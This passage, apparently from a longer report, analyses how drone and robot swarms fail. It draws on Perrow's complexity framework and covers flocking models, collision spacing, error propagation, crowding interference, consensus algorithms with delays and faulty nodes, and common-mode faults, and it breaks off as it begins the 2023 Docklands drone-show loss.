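The real robots had 12-degree cones and moved on the ground. Vega and colleagues tested groups of 4 to 11, and the simulated diagram correctly predicted that nine robots would be enough for a well-shaped circle. According to the same diagram, the circle grows as robots join until, at 31, it is too large to sustain and breaks into smaller groups. If that is right, a commander who added one robot to a working group of 30 could end up with several groups. The team didn't test this because it had only 11 robots.

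Such diagrams can also leave out behaviors. The pulsing and the collapsing circle are missing from the published ones because they arise only from very specific starting positions, which the simulations behind the diagrams did not use. Vega and colleagues also found rare cases near the edge of the circling region in which a circle formed and later fell apart. Each diagram is a flat slice through a space with five dimensions, one for each setting, and a real drone has many more than five settings.

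### How one obstacle can turn a flock around

A flock deep in the ordered region of its diagram can still be disrupted by something the diagram doesn't include. In *Small Obstacle in a Large Polar Flock*, Codina, Mahault and colleagues (2021) put one round obstacle in a simulated Vicsek flock. In a typical run, the flock had about 2.1 million particles and the obstacle covered less than 0.04 percent of the area. The whole flock repeatedly reversed direction, though it kept its direction when there was no obstacle.

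The reversals are an example of positive feedback, in which an effect strengthens its own cause. A dense clump of particles moving against the flow forms behind the obstacle. The particles in the clump outnumber those they meet, which turn and join them. The clump grows into a band that sweeps through the system until nearly all the particles move the other way. In much larger simulated flocks, several bands collided and set off new ones, and the flock almost never returned to steady flight.

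This happened only in part of the ordered region. The reversals were most frequent at a noise level of about 0.5, on a different scale from the 1995 model's, and became extremely rare at lower noise. Codina and colleagues instead inserted dense clumps of particles facing the wrong way. Below a noise level of about 0.40, the flock damped the disturbance and no clump, however dense, could reverse it. Noisier flocks amplified the disturbance.

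Front-to-back takeovers also occur in the simpler model in *Flocking in One Dimension* (2022), where particles can only move forward or backward along a line. Once the flock has spread out, a chance reversal of the few particles at the front can turn all the others.

These particles have no size, don't avoid each other and number in the millions. In the obstacle simulations, a particle that leaves one side of the square comes back in on the other, so a band can pass over the obstacle repeatedly. The results are therefore poor predictions for 30 quadcopters, but they are good evidence that it is hard to know everything a simple rule can do. Codina and colleagues published them 26 years after the Vicsek model appeared, and found that the standard theory of flocking, whose equations treat the flock as a fluid, does not produce the reversals. In the doctoral thesis *Boundary and bulk perturbations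 in vectorial active matter*, Fava (2026) judges that physicists understand freely moving flocks fairly well but know much less about flocks steered by a wall or an outside influence. Military drones will usually fly under at least one of these conditions.

### Thirty quadcopters outdoors

Vásárhelyi and colleagues had to make flocking rules work on aircraft that have weight, get old information from their neighbors and know their positions only to within 2 or 3 m. Many times a second, each drone adds up several velocities to get the one it tries to fly, up to a speed limit. These velocities keep it moving in its present direction at the flock's preferred speed, move it away from neighbors that are too close, reduce differences between its velocity and theirs, and make it react to walls and obstacles.

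The main innovation was an alignment rule that lets two drones differ in velocity only by as much as they could eliminate by braking before they meet. They must therefore fly at almost the same velocity when they are close together, but can differ more when they are far apart. Earlier models did not account for limited braking, and their drones oscillated at higher speeds.

Reynolds's third rule, cohesion, is missing. Walls that exist only in software keep the flock together instead. Near each wall, the computer places an imaginary drone flying inward, and real drones that approach the wall align with it. The obstacles are also virtual, with imaginary drones flying outward from them.

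The model has 11 settings, such as the strength of the repulsion and the distance at which it begins. Testing every combination of three values per setting would take 177,147 simulations. The team instead used an evolutionary algorithm, which keeps the best combinations and varies them over many generations. For each flight speed, the team ran 15,000 simulated ten-minute flights with 100 drones, which took a supercomputer between two and six days. The score multiplied six numbers between 0 and 1, which covered collisions, walls, speed, velocity matching and how well the flock stayed connected, so a value near 0 for any one of them made the whole score low.

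The best settings scored 0.92 at 4 m/s, 0.87 at 6 m/s and 0.80 at 8 m/s. When the team repeated the simulations 100 times with those settings, the averages fell to 0.81, 0.78 and 0.73, and drones occasionally collided. The search had favored dense flocks, because drones that fly close together match their velocities better. It had also found that a gentle repulsion starting farther out worked better than the strong short-range repulsion the designers had expected to be best. Before flying, the team moved away from the best-scoring settings, strengthening repulsion and alignment, and accepted a sparser, more sluggish flock for the sake of safety.

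The paper reports no flight of the new model with untuned settings, so the nearest comparison is the team's earlier work. *Outdoor flocking and formation flight with autonomous aerial robots* (Vásárhelyi, Virágh and Vicsek, 2014) describes outdoor flights of up to 10 drones. Their paths oscillated even in a simple circular arena, and the system did not work above 4 m/s. The 2018 paper also compares simulations of the new method and the older one, from *Flocking algorithm for autonomous flying robots* (Virágh, Vásárhelyi and colleagues, 2013). At a target speed of 4 m/s, the average match between the drones' directions, where 1 is perfect, was 0.63 with the old method and 0.92 with the new. The gain comes partly from the new alignment rule and partly from tuning, and the comparison cannot separate the two.

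The 30 real drones flew at one altitude in an area 200 to 260 m wide, at 4, 6 and 8 m/s, for 10 to 15 minutes at a time. They did not collide, although messages between them sometimes failed for about a second. Vásárhelyi and colleagues called this flock the largest yet reported to avoid collisions and obstacles outdoors without central control. Fifty fixed-wing drones had flown together at the Naval Postgraduate School, but at different altitudes and without an explicit method of avoiding each other. The US military had shown 103 small Perdix drones but had not published how they coordinated.

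In one flight that the team selected as typical, the drones flew back and forth along the diagonals of the square, turning back at the corners. In another, they settled into a circle. Nobody had programmed either pattern. Virtual obstacles broke up these patterns and made the group split and rejoin more often.

The team lists several limits. When a flock meets a wall, the drones behind press on those in front, as in a crowd of people, and the pressure grows with the number of drones. In simulations of larger flocks, the team relieved this pressure by adding obstacles. This contrasts with the reversals that Codina and colleagues found in a flock that follows different rules. A new type of drone also needs its own tuning. For a simulated flock at 32 m/s, the team mapped collisions against the range and delay of communication. Collisions disappeared when the range exceeded 240 m and the delay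 was below one second.

Flocking is also an easy case, because all the drones are going the same way. Balázs and Vásárhelyi (2018), in *Coordinated dense aerial traffic with self-driving drones*, had 30 drones fly to separate destinations through the same airspace, which they consider much harder than flocking. A swarm that divides up targets may be more like this traffic than a flock. The US Air Force had helped pay for the Budapest work, hoping for a flock with several levels of command. Vicsek (2019), in *Autonomous Mission Control of Drone Flocks*, reported to the sponsor that this had not been feasible, partly because university rules slowed purchasing and hiring, and that the flock performed nearly all the planned tasks without the levels of command.

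### Intended patterns and unplanned interactions

The Budapest flock is emergent in the ordinary sense, since no drone contains an instruction to form a flock. But the engineers wanted the flock, and Perrow's complexity axis is about interactions that nobody planned. The crowding at the wall began as an unwanted side effect, but the team found it in simulation and can design around it. The circling falls between these two cases, because nobody asked for it but it is common in groups that flock, so an experienced designer would not be surprised by it. It would still be a problem on a mission where the drones had to search the middle of the area.

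Some engineers reject this distinction. Cavalcante, Batista and Oquendo (2024), in *Looking back and forward*, argue that emergent behavior is unexpected by definition, and a system that depends on it is therefore a contradiction, since its designers must plan for the unexpected. Their example is a group of drones that belong to different city councils and form a flock to monitor a flood. They write that knowing how each drone behaves would not be enough to deduce the flock.

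Whether a group's behavior can be predicted from a single drone's depends on what counts as knowing how a drone behaves. If it includes how the drone reacts to neighbors, a computer can work out the flock's behavior, as Vicsek's did from one equation. If it means only how the drone flies alone, the group's behavior cannot be deduced, but this proves little, because nobody could deduce a gearbox from one gear either, and gearboxes are quite predictable. A better argument is that the designers in the flood example don't know in advance which drones will be available or what the flood zone will look like, so they cannot test the actual group in the actual conditions, however emergence is defined.

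Harwell and Gini (2020), in *Improved Swarm Engineering*, use "programmed" emergence for cases where robots' behaviors fit together and add up to the planned result. They do not count this as emergence, because anyone can predict the result from the parts. They reserve the word for effects beyond that sum. One of their measures of these effects scales up a small swarm's performance to the size of a larger swarm and subtracts it from what the larger swarm achieves. Suppose 10 robots move 20 boxes an hour and 20 robots move 50. Scaling up the small group gives 40 boxes, so interaction accounts for 10 more. If the 20 robots moved only 35, the result would be −5, and the robots would be getting in each other's way.

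This is a good answer to the claim that emergence is mysterious, because a pattern that engineers have designed, produced repeatedly and measured is not a surprise. But the measure can be calculated only after both swarms have been run, so it describes a pattern that has already appeared. Harwell and Gini warn that most studies use 20 to 40 robots and that some problems show up only in larger groups.

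The answer therefore covers the conditions that engineers have tested, with some room around them. The Budapest flock's test flights used 30 drones of one type at three speeds, with wind up to about 40 km/h and imaginary walls, and simulations extended this to 1,000 drones and 32 m/s. Neither the flights nor the simulations included a real cliff, a mixture of drone types or an enemy. Later testing methods can widen this range, but the obstacle case shows that even a one-line rule can behave in ways its users haven't seen after decades of study.

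### Feedback loops as a sign of complexity

Drones that follow local rules clearly have feedback loops, one of Perrow's signs of interactive complexity. Designers might remove such loops from a chemical plant, but they cannot remove them from the swarm, because without them the 30 quadcopters would be 30 separate aircraft. A centrally controlled group, such as Auterion's five drones in Maryland, shows this sign only weakly.

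Feedback loops are a weaker warning sign for swarms than for a reactor, though, because many of them stabilize the group. Harwell and Gini list both positive and negative feedback among the usual preconditions of self-organization. Repulsion and the braking rule dampen disturbances, while recruitment into a turning band amplifies them. Far inside the region that engineers have mapped, the damping loops dominate and add little unplanned interaction. Near its edge, a small disturbance can take over the group. A swarm can approach the edge mid-flight, as wind increases the noise or losses reduce the number of neighbors in range.

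## How a movement error spreads from drone to drone

Drones can disturb each other without exchanging messages, because they share airspace. If one drone brakes, its neighbor has to brake or swerve, and a third drone may have to react to the neighbor. Perrow treats proximity as a sign of this kind of interaction. On the tanker *Dauntless Colocotronis*, the oil tank and the engine room became connected only when the hull tore, whereas drones in a dense swarm are connected from takeoff. The strength of that connection depends mostly on the drones' spacing, speed and reaction time.

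### The gap that two drones need

Suppose two drones fly straight at each other, each at speed v. Each needs a time t to detect the other and begin braking, and then slows down at a rate a. During the delay a drone covers a distance of vt, and while braking it covers another v²/(2a). The two drones together need twice that much room:

gap = 2vt + v²/a

Suppose two drones fly toward each other at 15 m/s (54 km/h) each, react after 0.5 seconds and brake at 5 m/s². Together they cover 15 m during the delay and 45 m while braking, so they must start to react when they are 60 m apart. If a human operator had to notice the danger and give the order, and this made the delay two seconds instead of 0.5, the gap would have to be 105 m.

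| Speed of each drone | Gap with a 0.5 s delay | Gap with a 2 s delay |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 10 m | 25 m |
| 10 m/s | 30 m | 60 m |
| 15 m/s | 60 m | 105 m |
| 20 m/s | 100 m | 160 m |

The braking part of the gap grows with the square of the speed, so faster electronics help fast drones less than one might expect. At 15 m/s, drones that reacted instantly would still need a gap of 45 m.

*The impact of catastrophic collisions and collision avoidance on a swarming behavior* (Taylor and Nowzari, 2019) compares collision avoidance methods, one of which uses the same braking distance. It limits the speed at which two drones may approach each other to √(4a(d − D)), where d is the distance between them and D is the smallest distance allowed. Two drones that each fly at v approach at 2v, so they must be at least D + v²/a apart. The formula has no term for delay because Taylor and Nowzari assumed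 that drones sense their close neighbors instantly.

Two drones can also swerve. If each moves 1 m sideways in opposite directions, with the same acceleration of 5 m/s², the sidestep takes about 0.6 seconds and a gap of 34 m is enough. In open air, swerving needs less distance than braking. In a dense swarm, a drone may swerve into the path of a third one, which then has to swerve too.

Drones flying in the same direction need much less room. If the one in front brakes hard and the one behind brakes equally hard after its delay, a gap of vt is enough, which is 7.5 m at 15 m/s. This helps explain why the Budapest researchers found crossing traffic so much harder than flocking. A swarm that flies out as a flock and then splits up to attack from several sides changes from flocking to crossing traffic, and the gap it needs grows eightfold.

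### How an error grows along a line

A gap that is safe for two drones may be too small for twenty. Suppose each drone in a line follows the one in front, and its speed wobbles g times as much as that drone's. The nth follower's wobble is then gⁿ times the leader's. If the leader's speed wobbles by 1 m/s, the twentieth follower's wobbles by 6.7 m/s when g is 1.1, but by only 0.12 m/s when g is 0.9. Engineers call a line string stable if no wobble, fast or slow, grows as it passes down the line.

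A simple rule shows what determines g. Each drone sets its speed to k times the gap in front of it, as measured a time t earlier. The number k is the control gain. With k = 1 per second, a drone flying at 15 m/s keeps a gap of 15 m. A higher gain lets drones fly closer together but makes them react more sharply to every change in the gap. Under this rule, no wobble grows as long as k × t is at most ½, a condition also known from traffic models of cars in a lane. At speed v, the gap must therefore be at least 2vt. For drones flying at 15 m/s, that is 15 m with a delay of 0.5 seconds and 60 m with a delay of two seconds.

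The margin between damping a wobble and amplifying it is small. When a wobble repeats about every four seconds and the gap between drones is 15 m, each drone passes on about 0.9 of it. If the drones close up to about 12 m by raising the gain, each passes on about 1.1 times what it received. A leader's wobble of 1 m/s then makes the last gap in a line of 20 followers swing between roughly 7 and 18 m, and a wobble of a little over 2 m/s would close that gap completely. No drone in this line is faulty, and 12 m is well above the 7.5 m that one drone needs to follow another safely, so engineers who tested the drones in pairs would not find the problem.

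The wobble takes about a second to pass from one drone to the next, so it would take about 20 seconds to reach the end of the line. A supervisor could use that time if they or a program were watching the back of the line as well as the leader.

An error can grow more or less in a real swarm than in this line. A real drone cannot change its speed instantly, and the extra lag makes g larger. But a drone that averages the motion of several neighbors, as in the alignment rule, weakens the error of any one of them. An error must also pass through 999 links to travel the length of a single file of a thousand drones, but only nine to cross a ten-by-ten-by-ten block from front to back. Broadcasting the leader's speed to every drone would also stop much of the growth, although the swarm would then depend on messages that can arrive late or not at all.

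### Avoidance that disrupts the group

Collision avoidance is the obvious protection against these errors, but it can interfere with the group's task. Taylor and Nowzari simulated drones meant to form a rotating ring. In the original behavior, the drones passed through each other, and some circled in the opposite direction to the rest. Taylor and Nowzari gave them physical size and limited acceleration. They treated every collision as the loss of both drones and added replacements at the edge of the group to keep the number constant. They then tested four avoidance methods separately, each over a wide range of settings from reckless to cautious, and scored the ring from 0 (disorder) to 1 (perfect).

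All four collision-avoidance methods disturbed the ring, even with careful tuning. The cautiousness setting's effect on the ring's quality also appeared hard to predict. The ring is a demanding case because drones meet head-on at speed, and Taylor and Nowzari note that avoidance would hardly matter for drones spread over a wide area. Still, two rules that work separately had side effects when combined, which counts as complexity in Perrow's sense.

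Size can also change which behavior is safest. *Distributed Predictive Flocking for a Swarm of Miniature Vibration-Driven Robots* (2026) reports contacts between small robots in a closed arena. When the swarm grew from 50 to 100 robots, contacts rose 87-fold. The number of possible pairs only quadruples, so most of the increase must come from crowding. With 10 robots, the behavior without a common target was the worst of three, because the robots wandered and touched 25 times, while the other two behaviors produced no contacts. In large swarms, robots without a common target had fewer contacts because they never gathered in one place, so a ranking based on 10 robots would have been wrong for 100. At 100 robots, the worst behavior caused 103 times as many contacts as the best, with the same controller.

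### Where more robots stop helping

Robots in a group lose time avoiding each other well before they start to crash. Researchers call this interference and have studied it most in foraging, where robots search for objects and carry them home. Lerman and Galstyan (2002), in *Mathematical model of foraging in a group of robots*, found that when robots only have to collect objects, a larger group collects more in total but less per robot.

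Bringing the objects home makes the problem worse. *Mathematical Analysis of Multi-Agent Systems*, a later account of this work by Lerman, Galstyan and Hogg, describes a model that counts how many robots are searching, carrying an object home or avoiding another robot at each moment. They checked the model against simulations of one to ten robots collecting 20 pucks. A robot that met another stopped, turned by a random angle and drove on, which took about three seconds in one version. Encounters were twice as frequent near home as elsewhere because every robot had to go there.

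The model estimates the time a robot needs to get home as

time = 16 s × (1 + 0.08 × 3 × N)

where 16 seconds is the time without any interference, 0.08 is the rate of encounters near home, 3 is the length of an avoidance in seconds and N is the number of robots. For five robots this gives 35 seconds, and for ten it gives 54. In the simulations the total time for the task fell as robots joined, reached a minimum and then rose again, and the work done per robot fell with every addition. The avoidance maneuvers also grew longer in larger groups, because a robot that had turned away from one neighbor often met another.

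Such a series of avoidances is a chain of interference events, in which one maneuver makes the next one necessary. In *Guerrilla Performance Analysis for Robot Swarms*, Hamann, Aust and Reina look for signs of these chains in graphs of performance against swarm size. They distinguish graphs in which performance rises in a straight line, levels off, or rises and then falls. Engineers can use the shape to form a quick hypothesis about how the robots affect each other, but they then have to check it, because a curve that levels off may also mean that the task is finished.

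*Swarm Performance Indicators* (Milner, Sooriyabandara and Hauert, 2023) shows the third shape in a warehouse simulation. Robots had 500 seconds to deliver requested items in a 10 by 10 m space. Ten robots delivered 18 items, 50 delivered 56, 100 delivered 74 and 150 delivered 69. The average fell from 0.74 items per robot with 100 robots to 0.46 with 150. At that average, the 50 extra robots delivered about 23 items, but the original 100 delivered about 28 fewer than before.

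The group size at which productivity starts to drop depends on the system's design. Rosenfeld, Kaminka and Kraus compared groups of identical robots that used different coordination methods and found that productivity began to drop at a different size for each method. Groups whose robots interfered with each other more produced less. The layout also matters. Lerman and colleagues cite another team's robots, whose home was in the middle of the arena instead of at its edge. Crowding there was mild enough that the time needed for the task fell in proportion to the number of robots.

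These averages can hide runs in which the swarm fails. For *Do We Run Large-scale Multi-Robot Systems on the Edge?*, Kuckling, Luckey and colleagues (2023) ran the same simulations many times and looked at the individual results. In one task, robots pushed objects toward a goal, and the best size was about six robots. From ten robots upward, the 1,000 runs for each size split into successes and failures with little in between. A swarm that had to move toward a light was fastest at about 15 robots, but some runs also began to get stuck at that size. In a simulated warehouse with thousands of robots on rails, jams first appeared when about 10,000 robots an hour set out. At somewhat higher rates, some of the 96 runs worked perfectly while others nearly stopped.

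Kuckling and colleagues also offer a mathematical model of such collapses. For some settings, it has two stable states at the same swarm size, one productive and one jammed. If robots join one by one, the swarm stays productive until it reaches a threshold, where one more robot makes it collapse. It then recovers only after it has shrunk to a second, lower threshold. Near the critical size, a swarm can also work well for a long time before it jams, which they call living on "borrowed time". They present this as speculation for real systems, since all the evidence comes from simulations. If it holds for drones, it would weaken the evidence from short trials such as the Budapest flights.

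The most relevant work for military swarms comes from the Naval Postgraduate School. Clark, Mudrik and colleagues (*Scaling and Trade-offs in Multi-agent Autonomous Systems*, 2026) simulated three missions with a wide range of swarm sizes, speeds and sensor or weapon ranges. They then looked for a way to combine these settings into one number, the effective swarm size, that would predict the result.

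In the first mission, 4 to 20 underwater vehicles searched an area while some of them were lost at random. With communication between neighbors, the effective size was

N_eff = V × R × (N − 1) / (λ × A)

where V is the speed, R the range of the sensors, N the number of vehicles, λ the rate of losses and A the area. The share of the area searched rose steeply until N_eff was about 1 and then leveled off near 100 percent. Suppose vehicles with a sensor range of 10 m search one square kilometer and lose one vehicle for every 10 km that a vehicle travels. N_eff then reaches 1 with 11 vehicles, and a twelfth adds little. Without communication, N_eff had to exceed 10 for full coverage, which in this example means more than 100 vehicles.

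In the second mission, defenders chased targets that scattered in random directions. The effective size of the defending swarm grew with the number of defenders to the power 3/2, so doubling the defenders nearly tripled the number of targets they could handle efficiently. But in one engagement, the standard method used all ten defenders, while five were enough when Clark and colleagues let an optimizer plan the paths. The other five stayed at base.

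The third mission was a battle between two swarms, and the defenders needed about twice the attackers' effective number to win. The outcome also depended on a movement rule. In one run, each side had 40 drones with identical weapons, but only the attackers had a rule to steer around their opponents. The attackers spread out, the defenders ended up chasing them, and the attackers won. Clark and colleagues found this advantage hard to foresee without running the simulation.

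These results don't contradict the research on foraging, because they leave out what causes crowding there. In the battle simulation, drones on the same side push each other away, but none are lost in collisions with each other. In the search, messages arrive instantly, and extra units stop helping because the work is done. Clark and colleagues mention crowding only as a finding of others, and they don't claim to have found universal laws. A planner who used their formulas to choose a swarm's size would still need to check whether that many drones fit into the airspace.

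### Buying room with mass and speed

Wider spacing remedies most of these problems because it reduces chains of avoidance and allows a lower control gain, so errors die out along the line. *Optimal Scalability-Aware Allocation of Swarm Robots* (2025) expresses the critical size as a density, the number of robots per unit of space, so the same swarm can be overcrowded in one place but not in another.

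Wider spacing reduces mass, the number of drones that a commander can bring to one place at one time. At one altitude, a square kilometer holds about 280 drones spaced 60 m apart, but only about 90 spaced 105 m apart, the distance needed for a human to react. A formation of ten by ten drones flying at 15 m/s with 12 m gaps passes over a point in 7 seconds. With 60 m gaps it takes 36 seconds, which gives a defender five times as long to shoot at it. Stacking the drones at several altitudes, as the Naval Postgraduate School did with its 50 aircraft, recovers some of the mass until the drones have to descend to the same target.

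Flying more slowly is often the better choice. Reducing the speed from 15 to 10 m/s halves the head-on gap from 60 to 30 m, so four times as many drones fit into the same layer. But a drone that can stay in the air for 30 minutes can then fly only 18 km instead of 27, and it spends 50% longer within range of the defenses. Stronger braking also shortens the gap, without reducing the drone's range or exposing it for longer. At 15 m/s, doubling the braking to 10 m/s² shortens the gap by 22.5 m, to 37.5 m, while reacting instantly would shorten it by only 15 m.

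Designers can also change the task. In the simulations of *A Scalable and Adaptable Multiple-Place Foraging Algorithm for Ant-Inspired Robot Swarms* (2016), robots that delivered to several collection points lost less time avoiding collisions than robots that all went to one. The equivalent for an attack would be several targets or directions of approach, though drones on crossing paths need the larger head-on gap. Sending some drones home when the air is crowded may not reliably help. Kuckling and colleagues warn that withdrawing robots near the critical size may cause sudden jumps in performance, and their model suggests that a jammed swarm has to lose many members before it recovers.

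A dense swarm clearly shows proximity, one of Perrow's signs of complexity, while a widely spaced one shows it only weakly. Spacing also provides slack, which Perrow looks for when judging coupling. Drones that fly at 15 m/s and keep 80 m apart have 20 m more than they need, which allows for another 0.7 seconds of delay. At 12 m apart, they have no room for any more delay, and no human can act as a buffer between them.

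Quadcopters can also stop in the air and wait while their batteries last. Fixed-wing drones cannot, so "no delays possible" is almost literally true for them. But even quadcopters need room to stop, and an attack takes that room away by bringing the drones together over the target. A swarm that was loosely coupled on the way there can therefore become tightly coupled just as it begins to use its weapons.

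## What shared information, software and navigation do to a swarm

Wide spacing protects drones from each other's movements, but a wrong message can still reach any drone within radio range. Drones that coordinate by consensus send messages constantly, because they must agree on things like a truck's position before dividing the work. They also depend on the same software, navigation satellites and weather. The messages are relevant to interconnected subsystems, one of Perrow's signs of interactive complexity, and the shared dependencies are relevant to another, common-mode connections.

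### How drones agree without a leader

Olfati-Saber, Fax and Murray (2007), in *Consensus and Cooperation in Networked Multi-Agent Systems*, describe the standard rule. Each drone holds an estimate and keeps moving it toward the estimates of its neighbors, which here means the drones it exchanges messages with:

xᵢ' = Σ (xⱼ − xᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the estimate of drone i, xᵢ' is the rate at which it changes, and the sum runs over all the neighbors j. Suppose three drones estimate how far along a road a truck is. A puts it at 100 m, B at 110 m and C at 150 m. B can exchange estimates with A and C, but they cannot exchange estimates with each other. A's estimate starts to rise by 10 m per second and C's to fall by 40. The difference from A contributes −10 to B's rate and the difference from C contributes +40, so B's estimate rises by 30. The three changes add up to zero, so the average stays at 120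 m, and all three estimates converge on it. This works in any connected network with two-way links, even if no drone sees all the estimates.

For the whole group, the rule is x' = −Lx, where x is the list of the drones' estimates. The Laplacian matrix L has one row and one column per drone, with each drone's number of neighbors on the diagonal, −1 wherever two drones share a link, and 0 everywhere else. Multiplying L by x gives the total gap between each drone's estimate and its neighbors' estimates.

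Any disagreement in the group is a mixture of patterns that each shrink at a constant rate, and these rates are the eigenvalues of L. The smallest is always zero, because drones that already agree have nothing to change. The second smallest, λ₂, is the rate at which the slowest disagreement shrinks, so it sets the speed of agreement. In a ring of drones, this slowest pattern has high estimates in one half of the ring and low estimates in the other. The largest, λmax, is the rate for the disagreement that shrinks fastest, such as estimates that alternate between high and low around the ring.

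### The price of fast agreement

Messages take time to arrive, and a drone that corrects itself on old information can overshoot. Olfati-Saber and Murray, in *Consensus problems in networks of agents with switching topology and time-delays*, analyzed this case, and the group settles only if the delay is shorter than

π / (2λmax)

According to *Modeling and optimizing a distributed power network* (2013), the group oscillates forever at exactly this delay. The delay is then a quarter of one full oscillation, so a correction based on the last peak arrives just as the estimate passes through the middle and pushes it to an equally large error on the other side. With any longer delay, the swings grow.

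The table compares four networks of 20 drones. All have unit gain, meaning that a gap of 1 m to one neighbor changes an estimate by 1 m per second. The eigenvalues in the two middle rows come from Olfati-Saber and colleagues.

| Each drone exchanges messages with | λ₂ | λmax | Time until the slowest disagreement falls to 1% (no delay) | Longest tolerable delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two neighbors in a ring | 0.098 | 4 | 47 s | 0.39 s |
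| Four nearest neighbors in a ring | 0.48 | 6.24 | 10 s | 0.25 s |
| Whoever is in range, at random positions | 0.25 | 9.37 | 18 s | 0.17 s |
| All 19 others | 20 | 20 | 0.23 s | 0.08 s |

At a fixed gain, more links tighten the coupling. The fully linked group agrees about 200 times faster than the simple ring but tolerates only a fifth as much delay. If the fully linked group grew to 40 drones, its delay limit would fall to 0.04 seconds. The random network is probably the most like a real swarm, and it agrees more slowly and tolerates less delay than the four-neighbor ring because its links are uneven. Drones with few links slow the agreement, and the busiest drone, with eight neighbors, reacts too sharply.

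Designers can loosen this coupling by lowering the gain. At a gain of 0.2, the fully linked group tolerates a delay of 0.39 seconds, as much as the simple ring, and still agrees about 40 times faster. Each drone can also average its neighbors' pulls instead of adding them up, as the rule above does. The delay limit then never falls below π/4, or 0.79 seconds, however many neighbors a drone has. Olfati-Saber and colleagues point out that the group then generally settles on a weighted average in which well-connected drones count for more. Extra links are therefore more of a problem when a swarm keeps settings suited to a smaller one.

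Many drones also update in rounds, which can keep them from agreeing even without any delay. Suppose the drones in the simple ring hold estimates that alternate between 0 and 100, and each replaces its estimate with the average of its two neighbors'. Every drone then switches between 0 and 100 each round and never settles. The cause is too large a step in each update, which Olfati-Saber and colleagues describe as a mistake that researchers have repeated. If each drone includes its own estimate in the average, as the points in Vicsek's flocking model do, the alternation dies out.

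### When late messages produce the wrong answer

The delay limit assumes that a drone receives its own value as late as its neighbors' values. Almost all studies of the problem make this assumption, according to *The Most Exigent Eigenvalue* (2015). Seuret, Dimarogonas and Johansson (2008), in *Consensus under Communication Delays*, consider it less realistic than a model in which each drone reads its own value immediately from its sensors and only its neighbors' values arrive late. In that model, a connected network with two-way links reaches agreement however long the delay, provided it is constant. Proskurnikov and Calafiore (2020), in *New Results on Delay Robustness of Consensus Algorithms*, extend this result to bounded delays that vary and to networks that go long periods without communication.

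The appropriate model depends on the quantity the drones are agreeing on. A number in a drone's own memory is always up to date, but a drone takes time to turn and to measure its turn, and this lag acts much like a delay in its own heading value. The limit of π/(2λmax) is therefore a better guide for drones that match their movements than for drones that share information about a truck.

Agents that can reach agreement despite any delay may still agree on the wrong value. Seuret and colleagues simulated four agents with starting values of 0, 5, 15 and 20, which average 10. In one version, each agent's software treated its neighbors' values as zero until the first messages arrived. The agents agreed on 9.1 with a delay of 0.1 seconds, 6.25 with 0.6 seconds and 3.3 with 2 seconds. When they started with their neighbors' true values, they agreed on 10 every time. An operator who saw all four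 agents report 3.3 would have no reason to suspect a start-up setting.

### One drone with a fixed value

A drone that starts with a wrong estimate but follows the rule does limited harm. If 19 drones put a truck at 0 m and one puts it at 100 m, they all settle on 5 m. But if that one drone never changes its estimate, the others' estimates all move to 100 m. Olfati-Saber and colleagues describe this effect for a single agent, called a leader, that keeps its value while the others follow the rule.

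The links between drones determine how fast a false value spreads. In the fully linked group of 20, the 19 healthy drones reach 95 m after three seconds. In the simple ring, the drone farthest from the faulty one takes a little over two minutes to reach 95 m. A network that lets drones agree quickly also spreads a false value quickly, unless the drones filter what they receive.

The faulty drone doesn't have to be hostile. Di Cairano, Pasini and colleagues note in *Convergence Properties of Dynamic Agents Consensus Networks with Broken Links* that network failures or attacks can leave some agents only receiving or only transmitting. Under the consensus rule, a drone that receives nothing has no neighbors to move toward, so its estimate doesn't change. If its transmitter still works, the other drones converge on that estimate, and the broken receiver has made it the leader of the swarm. This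 unexpected effect of an ordinary component failure is a good example of what Perrow means by unplanned interaction. The failure also looks like success from outside, since all the drones agree.

As a protection, each drone can discard the estimate that differs most from the rest before it updates its own. Drones need several neighbors to do this. A drone in the simple ring that receives 0 from one side and 100 from the other can't tell which is wrong. Filtering can also discard a correct estimate, for instance when only one drone has a clear view of the truck. Deliberate deception is harder to handle than a stuck value, because a hostile drone can adapt its messages, and several could support each other's false reports. Olfati-Saber and colleagues say that networks with more than one type of agent are harder to analyze, particularly when some are adversaries, and they limit their analysis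 to cooperative groups.

If two drones hold different fixed values, the group never agrees. In the fully linked network, with one drone stuck at 0 m and another at 100 m, the rest would settle at 50 m, a position no drone observed.

### When the network splits

A hill or a jammer can cut a swarm's network in two. λ₂ is then zero, and the group as a whole can no longer agree, though each part still converges on its own average. If the four agents with values of 0, 5, 15 and 20 split into a low pair and a high pair, one pair would settle on 2.5 and the other on 17.5. The agents in each pair would agree perfectly, so none could detect the split from the estimates alone.

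The harm depends on what the drones do next. If each half holds its own auction, both could send drones to the same truck. The estimates converge again if the links come back, and Proskurnikov and Calafiore show that the silences can be arbitrarily long, provided enough contact keeps recurring. But their result covers only eventual convergence, and a corrected average cannot undo an attack a drone has already made. In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) list the behavior of individual drones that lose contact with the swarm or its leader among the issues specific to swarms. They expect it to be a core concern when the drones carry weapons.

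A split can also be useful. Until the halves reconnect, a false value in one cannot reach the other, so they are modules in Perrow's sense. A designer could separate groups on purpose and let them exchange only a few facts, though the whole swarm would then take longer to agree.

### Causes that reach every drone at once

Averaging reduces errors that differ from drone to drone. If 20 drones each misjudge a position by about 3 m in random directions, their average is typically off by about 0.7 m. But if a false satellite signal shifts all 20 by 30 m to the east, the average is also 30 m too far east. Filtering out outliers doesn't help, because no drone differs from the rest. The drones might not collide, since an equal shift leaves the distances between them unchanged, but the whole formation would be in the wrong place.

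Backups for satellite navigation can create new connections between drones. A drone that loses its satellite signal could work out its position from its distances to its neighbors, but any errors in the positions they report would then affect its own estimate. Perrow cites Hagen on this side effect of backups.

Identical software can cause the same failure in every drone, as Scharre described for missiles, but in a swarm the shared fault can also interact with the messages drones send each other. If every drone reads silence as zero, as the agents in the simulation did, they all make the same mistake at takeoff and then agree on the result. Using different software on different drones would reduce this risk, but the drones would then have to interpret each other's messages correctly. Communication between products from different companies was among the reported problems in the Navy's boat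 tests off California.

### The loss of 427 drones at Docklands

The best-documented mass loss of drones from one cause happened at a light show over Victoria Harbour in Docklands, Melbourne, on July 14, 2023, when the operator launched 500 small quadcopters and lost 427 of them in the water. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), the national accident investigator, reconstructed the flight from a recording of the control computer's screen, flight logs and security cameras in *Control issues and ditching involving RPA swarm of 500 Damoda Newton 2.2* (2025).

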